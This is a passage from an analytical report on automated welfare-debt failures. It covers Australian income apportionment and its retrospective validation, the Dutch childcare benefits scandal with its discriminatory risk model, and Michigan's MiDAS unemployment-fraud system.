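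*Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson 2023), a Commonwealth Ombudsman statement, gives the example of a casual worker whose $1,400 payslip covered 14 days, seven in each of two Centrelink fortnights. The worker earned $1,120 in the first fortnight and $280 in the second, but Centrelink's method assigned $700 to each.

Under the invented rule used earlier (a $600 benefit, $100 free, then 50 cents off per dollar), this mistake would cancel out over the two fortnights. The worker is due $90 and then $510, and spreading the earnings evenly gives $300 each fortnight, so the total is $600 either way. The total changes only when an extra dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by a different amount in each fortnight. The benefit runs out at $1,300 of earnings, so someone who earns $1,600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is due nothing and then $600. If Centrelink spreads the pay as $800 and $800,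 the person appears to be due $250 each fortnight, or $500 in total, and so to owe $100.

The error can also favour the recipient, as it would if Anna's pay were spread over her four weeks. The Parliamentary Library (2025) worked through a similar case using actual March 2020 rates and found a false overpayment of $62.70 over two fortnights. That is much less than Carla's $5,850 because apportionment typically shifted pay by a few days or weeks, while Robodebt's averaging could shift it by months.

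Anderson was satisfied that with apportionment, unlike Robodebt, the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law. He traced the error to decision-makers who misapplied a section in force from 2003, so it lay at least partly in office procedure. But officials told a Senate committee in November 2024 that the practice went back to at least 1991, and that they had not determined when or why it started.

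The practice came to light when Senator Rex Patrick questioned officials about it in October 2020. In February 2021 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sent two debts back to Services Australia for recalculation. By then the practice had ended, because an unrelated amendment, effective 7 December 2020, had changed the rule so that income counts when the employer pays it.

The old debts remained, and from July 2021 Services Australia paused reviews that might involve apportionment while it sought legal advice. Anderson (2023), in *Accountability in Action*, counted about 108,000 cases on hold that August, of which roughly 87,000 were potential debts that nobody had yet assessed. Reviews had been waiting an average of 427 days, against a target of 49. The following November, prosecutors told Services Australia that two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were still serving custodial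 sentences.

### What to do when nobody knows the date

Even after it was agreed that apportionment was unlawful, it was unclear how to calculate these debts correctly, because the payslips lacked dates. Matthew Chaplin's case settled much of that question. He worked casually at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014–15, and reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. His weekly payslips showed his total hours but not the days he worked, and his pay weeks did not line up with Centrelink's fortnights. In 2019 the government claimed $911.98 from him, which the tribunal later cut to $806.16.

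Chaplin argued that income could not count at all if an official could not tell when he had earned it, which took the agency's burden of proof about as far as it could go. The Full Federal Court rejected the argument in July 2025, by two judges to one according to papers filed in the High Court of Australia (2026). The High Court rejected it unanimously on 17 June 2026. According to the High Court of Australia's summary, *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), an official who is satisfied that someone received income but cannot tell when they earned it must count it in the fortnight in which they received it.

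This rule does not support spreading pay across fortnights, because it assigns the whole sum to one fortnight. It also would not have justified the debts that Robodebt based on annual totals.

### Changing the law to fit the calculation

In December 2025, before the High Court ruled, Parliament passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*. Under the Act, no decision about income from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020 is invalid merely because it relied on apportionment. The Act also sets a method for new calculations about those years. Officials must use daily earnings where the evidence shows them. Where it does not, they apportion the pay across the pay period. If they cannot do that either, they count the pay when the person received it, which is the method the department had persuaded the Full Federal Court to accept five months before the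 Act passed.

The government's case rested mostly on scale. Apportionment may have affected about 5.5 million debts, held by some 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion. The minister said that recalculating them by hand would cost billions and leave people in distress and uncertainty. Many of the records are gone. Ministers put the average age of the debts at 19 years and the median amount at $330 in a statement on the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*. The government also argued that recalculation hardly changed most debts. It said that spreading a payslip was a reasonable way to judge need, and cited how few people had challenged the practice in decades. The law since December 2020 gives this last argument some support, because it too can spread pay over several fortnights according to the period worked.

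The evidence that the debts hardly changed is weaker than the government suggested. Services Australia sampled 970 debts that involved employment income and found that 614 had relied on apportionment. It had enough evidence to recalculate 410 of these. The debt fell in 264 cases, by a median of $99, and rose in 119, by a median of $67. In 15 cases the government owed the person money, and in the other 12 the debt did not change. The $99 and the $330 come from different groups of debts, but a $99 reduction would matter on a typical debt.

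These results also do not show what share of reports were wrong. Only about 5 per cent of the recalculations used the exact days on which people had earned the money. Most counted pay when it arrived, so the results compare one approximation with another. The lack of challenges is also weak evidence. In August 2023 Services Australia had 6,654 requests on hold from people who wanted a debt explained, so many recipients probably could not see how it had treated their pay.

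The main objection is that the Act changed the law to fit the calculation. Someone who paid too much under the law at the time can no longer have the decision set aside for that reason alone. The charity Anglicare Australia said this denied people proper consideration of their cases and undermined confidence in the rule of law. The Parliamentary Library pointed out that the explanatory memorandum did not justify making the change retrospective. An agency that expects Parliament to validate its mistakes has less reason to look for them. People whose reviews were on hold keep some protection, because the new method starts with daily earnings if they can show them.

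Parliament validated apportionment, and in November 2025 it also validated child care subsidy decisions going back to 2018, for which the Department of Education's computers had used the wrong start dates. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.1) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that by November 2025 Services Australia had registered 144 issues of legal non-compliance. The agency thought 16 of them needed legislation, and the practice was continuing in 12 of those.

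Sometimes the error is in the statute. A 2018 amendment accidentally entitled some parents with less than 35 per cent of a child's care to payments from the other parent. Services Australia identified this in 2019 but kept applying the old policy because it expected people to see the legal result as "unfair and nonsensical". The case for amending the law is stronger here than for apportionment, where the fortnightly rule was deliberate. Even so, the Ombudsman objected that the agency had knowingly disregarded the law for years, and said that a government planning a retrospective fix should announce it.

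### Stopping, recalculating, waiving or amending

Stopping the software is the obvious first step while it is still harming people, and the delay of almost ten months over the cancellations shows the harm of waiting. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) statement *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025) called for an end to the whole compliance framework, but the government paused only some of its penalties. Stopping the software does not help people it has already harmed. In the apportionment case, pausing reviews left some of them worse off in one respect, because their unresolved debts stayed on file.

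Recalculation is the most accurate remedy when there are few cases and the records survive. The employment department is reviewing each of the 964 cancellations, and compensation payments have begun. With 5.5 million debts and missing payslips, recalculation would take years and often produce another estimate.

Anderson had suggested in 2023 that the agencies consider waiving the apportionment debts on a large scale, though he noted that a waiver would not help people who had already repaid or whom Centrelink had underpaid. The Robodebt refunds had helped people who had already repaid. For apportionment, the only overpayments waived were about 1.2 million small ones that had not yet been formally raised as debts.

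For everyone else it combined validation with fixed payments. Under the rates the minister announced, people get back all of a debt under $200, and $200, $400 or $600 for any other debt, depending on its size. Someone with five debts of $300 could receive $1,000, while someone with a single debt of $15,000 would receive $600. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up any claim against the government over the apportionment. The scheme covers only debts from September 2003 onward, though the practice was inconsistent with the law from at least 1991.

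Some of the roughly 202,000 people left out of the Robodebt class action because they had supplied their own income details may also receive these payments. The Parliamentary Library thought Centrelink had probably used apportionment to calculate many of their debts. The 2025 Act excludes Robodebt from validation, but the library found it unclear whether the exclusion covers these debts.

The amendment that took effect in December 2020 fixed the calculation for the future but did not change anyone's past rights. It replaced the day someone earned the money, which Centrelink often could not establish, with the day they were paid, which employers record.

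## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, too, a benefits agency pursued people for debts now widely considered unfair. There, however, the highest court that heard their cases approved the agency's method for eight years.

Under the Childcare Act (Wet kinderopvang), in force since 2005, the state pays working parents part of the cost of childcare. The benefits department of the tax administration, now a separate agency called Dienst Toeslagen, pays an advance during the year and settles the final amount afterwards. In 2009 it began checking systematically whether parents were entitled to the money they had received. It often demanded money back for several years at once, and the debts could reach tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary investigation reported in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned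 the following month.

The size of the debts came from a reading of the statute, and an official label of "intent or gross negligence" kept many parents from paying in instalments. A discriminatory risk-detection algorithm chose which applications officials would check. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) instead gives what is now the usual account of the cause, that an anti-fraud policy based on this algorithm wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds.

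### A year's benefit for a small shortfall

Parents had to pay the childcare provider's whole bill, including their own contribution, and have a valid written agreement for the care. The Act did not specify what should happen to parents who only partly met these conditions. The agency read it to mean that a parent who could not prove they had paid all the year's costs had no right to any benefit for that year. Lawyers call this the all-or-nothing approach.

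The finance ministry's decree that replaced it, *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2019), gives an example. A provider bills a parent €10,000 for the year. The benefit covers 90 per cent, so the parent receives an advance of €9,000 and has to add €1,000. The parent pays the provider only €9,500. Under the decree, the benefit is 90 per cent of what the parent paid, or €8,550, so the agency reclaims €450, and the parent still owes the provider €500.

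Under the older reading, the same parent had no right to any benefit and owed the agency the full €9,000. Most of that money had already gone to the provider. The parent had expected to spend €1,000 on childcare that year but would bear the whole €10,000.

| Parent paid, of a €10,000 bill | Reclaimed under all-or-nothing | Reclaimed under the 2019 decree |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €0 | €0 |
| €9,500 | €9,000 | €450 |
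| €5,000 | €9,000 | €4,500 |
| €0 | €9,000 | €9,000 |

The two methods give the same result for a parent who paid the whole bill and for one who paid nothing. In between, the older method reclaimed 90 cents more than the newer one for every euro the parent had properly paid, so the excess was largest for parents who had paid nearly the whole bill.

The court that approved this reading later reviewed its own record in the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). The amounts it lists vary widely. In one 2011 case, parents could account for only €1,600 of about €60,000. In another, parents who received €15,937 for 2014 could not account for €2,174. Commentators often cite a parent who had to repay thousands of euros over a gap of €190. The court's list includes a gap of €190 in a benefit of €17,061, but the court adds that its legal working group qualified the example,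 so it is not the best one to rely on.

### What parents had to prove

Dutch law itself required parents to account for the money, whereas Australian law required the agency to prove a debt and the procedure shifted that burden to recipients. Dutch parents had to show their agreement with the childcare provider and their payments, and a parent who could show neither lost the benefit even if a childminder had looked after the children all year.

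The way the agency ran the scheme made this harder. Between 2005 and 2009 it mostly paid advances with little checking. It made its decisions to reclaim money for those years later, between 2009 and 2014. Until 2012 it generally paid the advance to the parents, who had to pass it on to the childminder or provider. Many parents kept no records. Some had relatives who had always minded the children for little or nothing and could now receive substantial sums through the scheme. Some had given their government login to a person or firm that applied in their name, and could not explain afterwards where the money had gone.

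Having the documents did not always protect parents. Parents and their lawyers told the court's reviewers that papers they had sent to the agency were missing from the case file. In some cases the court let them submit the evidence again on appeal. In 2016 the court also ruled that the agency could not reclaim money if it had asked a parent for information, received it, and then done nothing with it for at least three years. If the parent's evidence had disappeared in the meantime, the agency could not hold that against the parent.

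### Why appeals failed until 2019

A parent could object to the agency, then go to a district court, then appeal to the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest administrative court for these cases. Between 2008 and 2020 the division ruled on 1,591 childcare benefit appeals, about 1,000 of them over decisions that a parent had no right to any benefit. Parents won on various other points, but until October 2019 they did not win on the all-or-nothing reading of the law.

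The first cases made that reading look reasonable. Many of the parents whose appeals reached the court in 2011 and 2012 had no proof of payment, and some district judges remembered strong signs of deliberate abuse. A parent who cannot account for any of the costs owes the same debt under both methods, so the court adopted a general rule based on cases in which the rule's harshness made no difference.

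The court, the judicial division of the Council of State, also relied on the structure of the legislation, which required parents to account for the benefit and to pay a contribution themselves. Parliament had deliberately left out a hardship clause, and the court treated this as another reason to be strict. Such a clause lets officials depart from a rule when the result would be unjust. The Council's advisory division had told the government that a system handling so many payments needed one. The government did not follow the advice, and the House of Representatives voted down amendments to add one.

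At hearings the agency argued that a milder rule would invite abuse. If it could reclaim only the unpaid contribution, a parent who skipped the payment would lose nothing even if caught, and the agency caught few people. This concern about deterrence is serious, but the usual deterrent is a fine, which requires proof of misconduct. Reclaiming €9,000 over an unpaid €500 worked like a very large fine without that proof.

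There was also political pressure for strict enforcement. In 2013 the press exposed a fraud by a Bulgarian criminal gang, and members of Parliament repeatedly demanded stricter enforcement. In 2014 the House rejected a motion to investigate how harsh the agency's recoveries were. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, the division's chair, attributes the 2011 decision to the text of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. He acknowledges that the court then kept to its strict approach for too long.

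From late 2012 the division increasingly heard cases from parents who could account for part of the cost, and from about 2015 cases from parents who had left only part of their own contribution unpaid. The district court in Rotterdam had already started to apply proportionality, so that the amount reclaimed reflected the size of the shortfall. It wrote to the division to explain why, and judges from both courts discussed the letter at a meeting in February 2014. The division kept its position, never replied to the letter, and did not address the Rotterdam judges' arguments in its rulings.

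The division's judges and lawyers debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Several later said that colleagues stressed uniform rulings so heavily that it was difficult to raise doubts about the outcome of a particular case. The court had held that the statute required the strict result, so it thought it could not apply the general principle of proportionality. In its 2021 review, the court described this as a trap of its own making.

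In 2016 the Council of State eased the rules slightly, limiting recoveries to the previous five years and ruling that the agency could not reclaim money over very small differences. In March 2017 it ruled for parents whose advances the agency had stopped abruptly while investigating a childminding agency in Eindhoven. A lawyer in the tax administration wrote a memo about these rulings, but the accounting firm PwC later found that the administration had done nothing with it.

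The court also steered about 100 cases, roughly a tenth of those about the loss of a whole year's benefit, towards settlements. These helped the parents concerned, but nobody registered them and the district courts did not know about them, so they relieved the pressure to change the rule. In Australia the department kept averaging out of open court by giving way in individual cases. The Dutch rule survived in much the same way, although here the judges encouraged the settlements, apparently with good intentions.

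Other legal arguments also failed. Barkhuysen and van Emmerik (2019) annotate a July 2018 ruling about a mother who had used after-school care for her two daughters in 2014. The court held that reclaiming her benefit did not interfere with her right to family life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

The administrative judges had an incomplete picture of what happened to parents who lost, because the civil courts dealt with debt collection. When judges asked about the consequences, the agency's representatives always said that parents could repay in 24 monthly instalments suited to their means, after which the agency would not collect the rest, unless the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence. The representatives did not mention that the calculation left out some of the parents' other debts. Parents with a payment plan could therefore still face forced collection.

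In two rulings on 23 October 2019, the court reinterpreted the same provisions to leave room for proportionality. It held that the agency had to weigh the parent's interests both when it set the benefit and when it reclaimed money. In the second ruling, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotate, the court said that the large number of cases over the years had shown how severe the financial consequences were. The court also cited reports by the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council. It allowed parents who had lost under the old interpretation to ask the agency to reconsider, and Parliament later added hardship provisions to the law.

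The court apologised in 2021 for having waited too long. A second parliamentary inquiry judged the administrative courts more harshly in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluding that they had known of the devastating results of government policy and ignored them. The inquiry seems right about the size of the debts, because the sums were in the case files and the Rotterdam judges had complained about them. The court has a better excuse for not knowing about forced collection, although it could have pressed the agency harder.

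These rulings make it hard to use the test suggested earlier, whether a judge who applied the rule by hand would reach the same result as the system. The highest court reached the agency's result in 2015 but would have rejected it in 2020 under the same provisions. Most legal scholars who wrote about the question after the reversal thought the earlier interpretation was wrong, though a minority defended it. Before the reversal, the agency's calculations were accurate under the law as the court read it, so no programmer could have found the error by checking the program against the case law.

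### The label of intent or gross negligence

The agency could label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross negligence" (opzet of grove schuld) if it suspected that the parent had deliberately given false information or left something out. It could then use the label as a ground for refusing the parent a personal payment plan.

Suppose the parent in the ministry's example makes the same €500 mistake for three years, owes €27,000 and can spare €100 a month. Under the plan the agency described in court, the parent would pay €2,400 over two years and the agency would not collect the rest. With the label, the parent could lose the plan, and the agency could try to collect the whole €27,000.

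Much therefore depended on how the agency decided that someone had acted deliberately. Dienst Toeslagen acknowledges in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an account of its own procedures, that in some periods any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. During those periods it used the size of the debt as a proxy for the parent's state of mind.

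The size of a debt is a poor proxy for intent under any rule, and a much worse one under the all-or-nothing reading, because the debt then depended on how much benefit the family received and hardly at all on the size of the mistake. A parent with an expensive nursery and a missing €500 could easily owe more than a parent who had invented a small claim. A small mistake could produce a debt above the threshold, which led to a finding of intent, and the parent could then no longer pay gradually. Robodebt's ten per cent fee also treated a debt as evidence of fault, though it cost people far less.

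From 2015 the court required strong grounds for a finding of intent, but this helped only parents who appealed. The 2024 inquiry concluded that the laws and regulations had erased the difference between fraud and mistakes, and that the state treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. The label is probably the clearest example, and it required only an instruction that equated a large debt with intent, not software.

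### How the risk model chose cases

From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran a risk-classification model every month, just before paying out housing and childcare benefits. It had announced the model as a measure against organised benefit fraud, but it also said the aim was to protect applicants from their own mistakes.

The model gave each new application, and each change to an existing one, a risk score based on indicators with varying weights. The agency sent the highest-scoring applications to staff, almost 93,000 over the life of the model, or nearly 1,200 a month on average. Staff compared each application with the legal requirements, asked for documents where necessary, and decided whether to pay, reduce or stop the benefit. New applicants received nothing until this review was finished, while people who had reported a change continued to receive the old amount.

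The model used nationality data. Bouwmeester writes that it treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, while the agency refers only to "nationality". In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use was unlawful and discriminatory. The agency permanently stopped using the model that month because it did not comply with European data protection law. The authority imposed a fine in December 2021.

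Removing the nationality indicator would probably not have ended the discrimination. A later analysis found that another indicator, which the agency called "leeftijd-BSN" ("age" plus the abbreviation for the citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

Biased selection for checks is especially harmful when the rule being enforced is harsh. Suppose two families each have €500 of unpaid childcare bills. The model gives one a high score because of the parents' nationality, and an official finds the shortfall and reclaims €9,000. Nobody checks the other family, which keeps its benefit. The official would have applied the same rule to either family, but the parents' nationality determined which one was checked and had to repay. In December 2021 the government told Parliament that people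 with the highest scores had faced a greater chance of a large correction because the agency applied the law too strictly.

### Did an algorithm declare families fraudsters?

The timing suggests that the model did not cause the scandal, since it did not start until April 2013. The agency began its systematic recoveries after 2009, the court accepted the all-or-nothing reading in 2011, and by the end of 2012 the court had ruled on 328 childcare benefit appeals.

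Parents also came under scrutiny in other ways. The Eindhoven investigation team looked at parents because they used a particular childminding agency. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report covered that investigation's disproportionate treatment of 232 families.

The model selected 26,054 childcare applications, and the agency wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as frauds. These figures count different things, but their similarity makes it easy to blame the model for too much. According to the agency, the model selected applications for childcare or housing benefit from more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were later recognised as victims of the scandal. By June 2026 the state had compensated 44,000 people. If both counts are right, the model had selected about one in eight of them. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the 5,500 dates from January 2024 and the state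 went on recognising victims after that. But the one-in-eight figure may also overstate the model's part, since it includes people whom the model selected only for their housing benefit.

The agency's main claim is that staff, not the model, made every decision about people's benefits. The 2024 study examined whether staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. Staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 2,400 old files, half from the model and half from other checks. For childcare, the comparison group was people who received large benefits, whom the agency had considered likely to have made mistakes.

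The two groups looked much alike. In the childcare files, staff wrote to ask for information in 448 of the 600 model cases and 499 of the 600 others. They phoned the applicant or a third party in 96 model cases and 77 others. Excluding a subgroup chosen because its members were recognised victims, 146 of 500 people in the model's group later gained that status, against 145 of 500 in the comparison group. These nearly equal rates are the study's best evidence that harm came from the way officials handled checks in general, regardless of what had led them to a file.

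The largest difference was in how often staff put a marker on a person's file, which sent every later application or change for manual checking. They added it in 233 of the 600 childcare cases from the model and in 186 of the others. The marker seldom led to new requests for documents.

The study cannot establish much more than that. In both groups, the researchers chose files by outcome, taking 100 in which staff had stopped the benefit, 100 in which they had cut it heavily, and so on. This fixed the number of stoppages in advance, so the comparison cannot show whether selection by the model made a stoppage more likely. For housing benefit, the researchers concluded that their comparison group had been unsuitable. They also left out the label of intent, among the most damaging consequences a parent could suffer, because the files did not contain it.

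Separate figures show that the agency attached the label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases the model selected, or about 12 per cent, and in under 1 per cent of the housing cases. The agency suggests that the debt threshold may explain the gap, since childcare debts were larger. Without the same figures for people selected in other ways, nobody can tell whether the model added to the risk of being labelled.

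The researchers also recorded which steps staff took without reassessing any application to see whether staff had decided correctly. Without such a check, the agency's figure that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the selected cases does not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the people affected had no right to the money, but others had presumably made small mistakes or failed to answer a letter.

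The detailed results support that last possibility. Among 100 childcare cases in which staff had stopped the benefit after the model selected the case, they had asked for information in 92, and in 88 of those they received no answer or an incomplete one. The law then required them to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping the benefit, but they sent reminders in only 6 of the 88 cases. In some of its procedures, the agency stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder, which was also unlawful. So staff did decide these cases themselves, but often because they had received no answer, and without sending the required reminder.

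Few people contested the outcome. The 93,000 selections led to about 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. In the childcare sample, 46 of the 67 people who objected or asked for a review got at least some of what they wanted. People who complain are likely to have better cases than those who don't, so this success rate is weak evidence about everyone else's.

Two professors, a social psychologist and a statistician, supervised the study and endorsed its report. They had also chaired its meetings and helped design it, so they were not outside reviewers. But they qualified its main conclusion, cautioning that even if staff treated all the groups alike, the treatment may have been needlessly harsh.

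According to the agency's summary, the 2024 inquiry criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and the agency for confusing the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. The inquiry also found that the agency had passed on unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores, which made matters worse for the people concerned. PwC had concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores with other bodies did not directly lead to corrections or stoppages.

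These findings are compatible with the agency's study, because the inquiry objected to how files were selected, which the study did not examine. The agency found no mention of nationality in any of the 2,400 files and concluded that nationality had played no part in how staff handled them. That conclusion is reasonable based on the written record, although an official can often guess a person's background from a name. It does not affect the ruling that nationality unlawfully influenced whose files officials reviewed.

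According to the agency, nobody can now reconstruct why the model selected a particular application. A parent who suspects discrimination can therefore learn that the model selected their application, but not whether it would have done so without the unlawful data.

### Compensation, and payments to the wrong people

The government set up a compensation scheme in 2020 and expected several thousand victims. Many more came forward, and 44,000 people had received compensation by June 2026, typically €30,000 or more. The agency's December 2024 study left open whether people should also receive something merely because the model had selected them.

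In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. NL Times' English summary, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), attributes this to seven closely involved sources and to internal emails and memos. If the figure is right, about 45 per cent of the recipients received money that was not intended for them, at a cost of at least €600 million.

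The dispute is about one ground for compensation. The government had decided that the tax administration denied parents a chance to respond, and showed bias, if it stopped their benefit without sending a "stop letter". Compensation officials believed parents who said they had received no letter. According to NRC's sources, officials warned from the outset that the tax administration still had records of the letters and that many of these parents had received one. Successive state secretaries, the junior ministers in charge, knew of the records but did not let the compensation staff use them. Earlier in 2026 the government's own auditors confirmed that the records existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy.

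The ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It said that when the scheme began, people widely assumed the records were incomplete, so the government had chosen to put the parents' account first. That was understandable after years in which parents lost everything over a missing receipt. But the compensation scheme then accepted a parent's word about a missing letter as proof against the agency, without checking records that could have settled the point. This test was also unreliable, like the agency's earlier practice of treating a missing document as proof against the parent.

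The figure of 20,000 is uncertain, and the ministry said that it could not reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. That answer is convenient for the ministry but has some merit, because a copy of a stop letter shows only that the agency warned a parent before the money stopped. A parent who received every letter could still have been treated unfairly, for example by losing €9,000 over an unpaid €500.

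## Silence and missing records as proof: Michigan unemployment fraud and UK Child Benefit

Dutch officials often stopped a family's childcare benefit because nobody had answered a letter. Michigan's unemployment agency went further and treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. The British tax authority stopped Child Benefit for almost 24,000 families because travel records showed someone leaving the country but showed no return. The Michigan and British agencies both treated missing information as evidence of a breach, although information can go missing for many innocent reasons and the agencies had caused some of the gaps.

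### What counts as fraud in Michigan

Michigan pays unemployment benefits to people who are out of work, looking for a job and able to start one, provided they were not fired for misconduct and did not quit without good cause. To stay eligible, they answer questions by phone or online every two weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* sets out the legal test for fraud, which requires an overpayment caused by a material misrepresentation or omission that the claimant made intentionally, not by honest mistake.

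In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud and decide cases. Fast Enterprises designed the software. Another contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture", because staff were reluctant to find fraud when they thought the penalty too harsh. That reluctance was the kind of safeguard Hartzog and colleagues want designers to keep.

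### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to list a worker's pay for each of the quarter's 13 weeks. When an employer gave only the total, MiDAS divided it equally among the weeks, as Robodebt did with annual income. It did so even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of those weeks, according to another opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

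In an invented example, Erik earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and receives $300 a week in benefits for the other seven. He reports everything correctly, but his employer reports only the quarterly total, so MiDAS spreads it over all 13 weeks and counts about $462 as earnings in each week he was on benefits.

MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire, which they had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. The first question was whether they had intentionally provided false information. The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. If they answered that they needed the money, or that someone else had filed the claim or the fortnightly report for them, the program recorded intentional fraud, even if they had answered no to the first question. Needing money is a poor reason for believing one is entitled to benefits,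 but it is not evidence of lying. The program could not establish whether claimants had meant to deceive the agency.

The program also recorded intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply in time. Many claimants had little chance to reply. MiDAS searched back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long before. Those who had chosen electronic correspondence got a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention eligibility or fraud. Mail often came back undeliverable, and the agency kept writing to the same addresses.

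The program then issued two notices with the same title and form number. One gave a reason for the overpayment, and the other stated, without explanation, that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Neither referred to the other, and they often carried different case numbers. A third document demanded the overpayment and a penalty. For a first finding, the penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500, and four times otherwise. Raising an overpayment from $499 to $500 therefore raised the total owed from $1,497 to $2,500.

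If the agency reclaimed all seven weeks of Erik's benefits, it would demand $2,100 plus a penalty of $8,400, and add interest of one per cent a month. He would have 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, and many people learned of the demand only after the deadline. If Erik did not pay, MiDAS would issue requests to intercept his state and federal tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of his wages.

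Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the main federal lawsuit, collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer told the agency that she had quit. She did not return the questionnaire, and in May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She claimed that she had not known about the questionnaire. The evidence is mixed, because somebody checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted in testimony that she might have had some notice. But even if she had read the questionnaire and ignored it, her silence would not have shown that she had lied about why she left the job.

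### Human decisions that followed the program

Staff could carry out every stage of the MiDAS process except generating the questionnaire, although people often describe the system as having run without them. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* originally alleged that it ran with almost no staff involvement, but they abandoned that claim and argued that human oversight was cursory at best. In Cahoo's own case, an examiner had opened the fraud file.

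According to the district court, staff who made fraud determinations themselves followed the same decision trees as the program. An official who recorded that no reply had arrived, and then followed the branch for no reply, reached the result the computer would have reached. So an official's name on a decision does not show that anyone considered the claimant's intent.

### How much silence proves

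An unanswered questionnaire is evidence of fraud only to the extent that fraudsters are less likely than honest people to answer. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed fraud. Sixty per cent of the fraudsters fail to reply, and so do half of the 900 innocent people, because they have moved or do not open the email. If the agency treats silence as fraud, it records fraud against 60 guilty people and 450 innocent ones, so 88 per cent of its findings are wrong. A failure to reply raises the chance that a person committed fraud only from 10 per cent to about 12.

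If the agency had reached nearly everyone, and only five per cent of the innocent had stayed silent, it would have recorded fraud against 60 guilty people and 45 innocent ones. Silence would then be useful evidence, although 43 per cent of the findings would still be wrong. How much an agency can infer from silence depends heavily on how many of its letters reach people. Michigan's agency made no effort to check whether its addresses for former claimants were still valid.

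One argument for default rules is that without them a fraudster could escape by ignoring every letter. Courts also routinely rule against people who do not turn up. But a default rule need not include a finding of intent. The agency could have reclaimed any overpayment its records proved, and imposed the penalty only when someone had investigated whether the claimant intended fraud.

### The state's review and the 93 per cent figure

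In April 2015 claimants sued state officials in *Zynda*. That August the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions. According to the court opinion on FindLaw, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered this after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The parties settled *Zynda* in February 2017, and the agency agreed to review the fraud findings it had made while the automatic process was running.

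The agency chose to review all its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, although it estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of them might have come from automatic decisions. The examiners overturned every finding that was based on a claimant's failure to respond.

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that about 93 per cent of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong. In the *Cahoo* opinion on FindLaw, it appears only as the plaintiffs' allegation of a "93% margin of error rate", which one of the officials they sued denied knowing about. As usually cited, the figure is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest claimants accused of fraud. It cannot be extended to the findings in which staff took part, which the agency estimated were the large majority. The boundary between the two groups is unclear because the parties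 used the term "auto-adjudication" inconsistently.

Overturning a finding also does not establish that the person was honest. When the examiners threw out every finding based on silence, they must have cleared some people who had committed fraud, along with others who had been overpaid by mistake. A high reversal rate is strong evidence that the agency had not proved its accusations, but weaker evidence about what the accused had done. The same problem arises with the debts that the Australian government cancelled.

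The United States Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment systems, reached similar conclusions from its own inspection in November 2015. It found that Michigan had broken federal law by determining intent without having staff assess it, and that most of the intentional fraud cases it reviewed had been decided automatically because the claimant had not returned a questionnaire. It also objected to debts based on income spreading, and to questionnaires that gave claimants too few ways to explain themselves. In reply to an earlier warning, Moffet-Massey said that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no rule limiting automatic decisions.

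### The lawsuits

In *Cahoo*, the plaintiffs claimed that Michigan had taken their property without due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair notice and a hearing. They sued agency officials and three contractors, and wanted to represent everyone whose fraud finding had involved MiDAS, about 67,000 people by their count. The district court refused to allow a class action because these people had gone through different stages of the system and suffered different consequences. It thought a class action might have suited those accused solely because they had not returned the questionnaire. But the named plaintiffs in that group had failed to list the lawsuit as an asset when they filed for bankruptcy, and the judge expected that problem to dominate the case.

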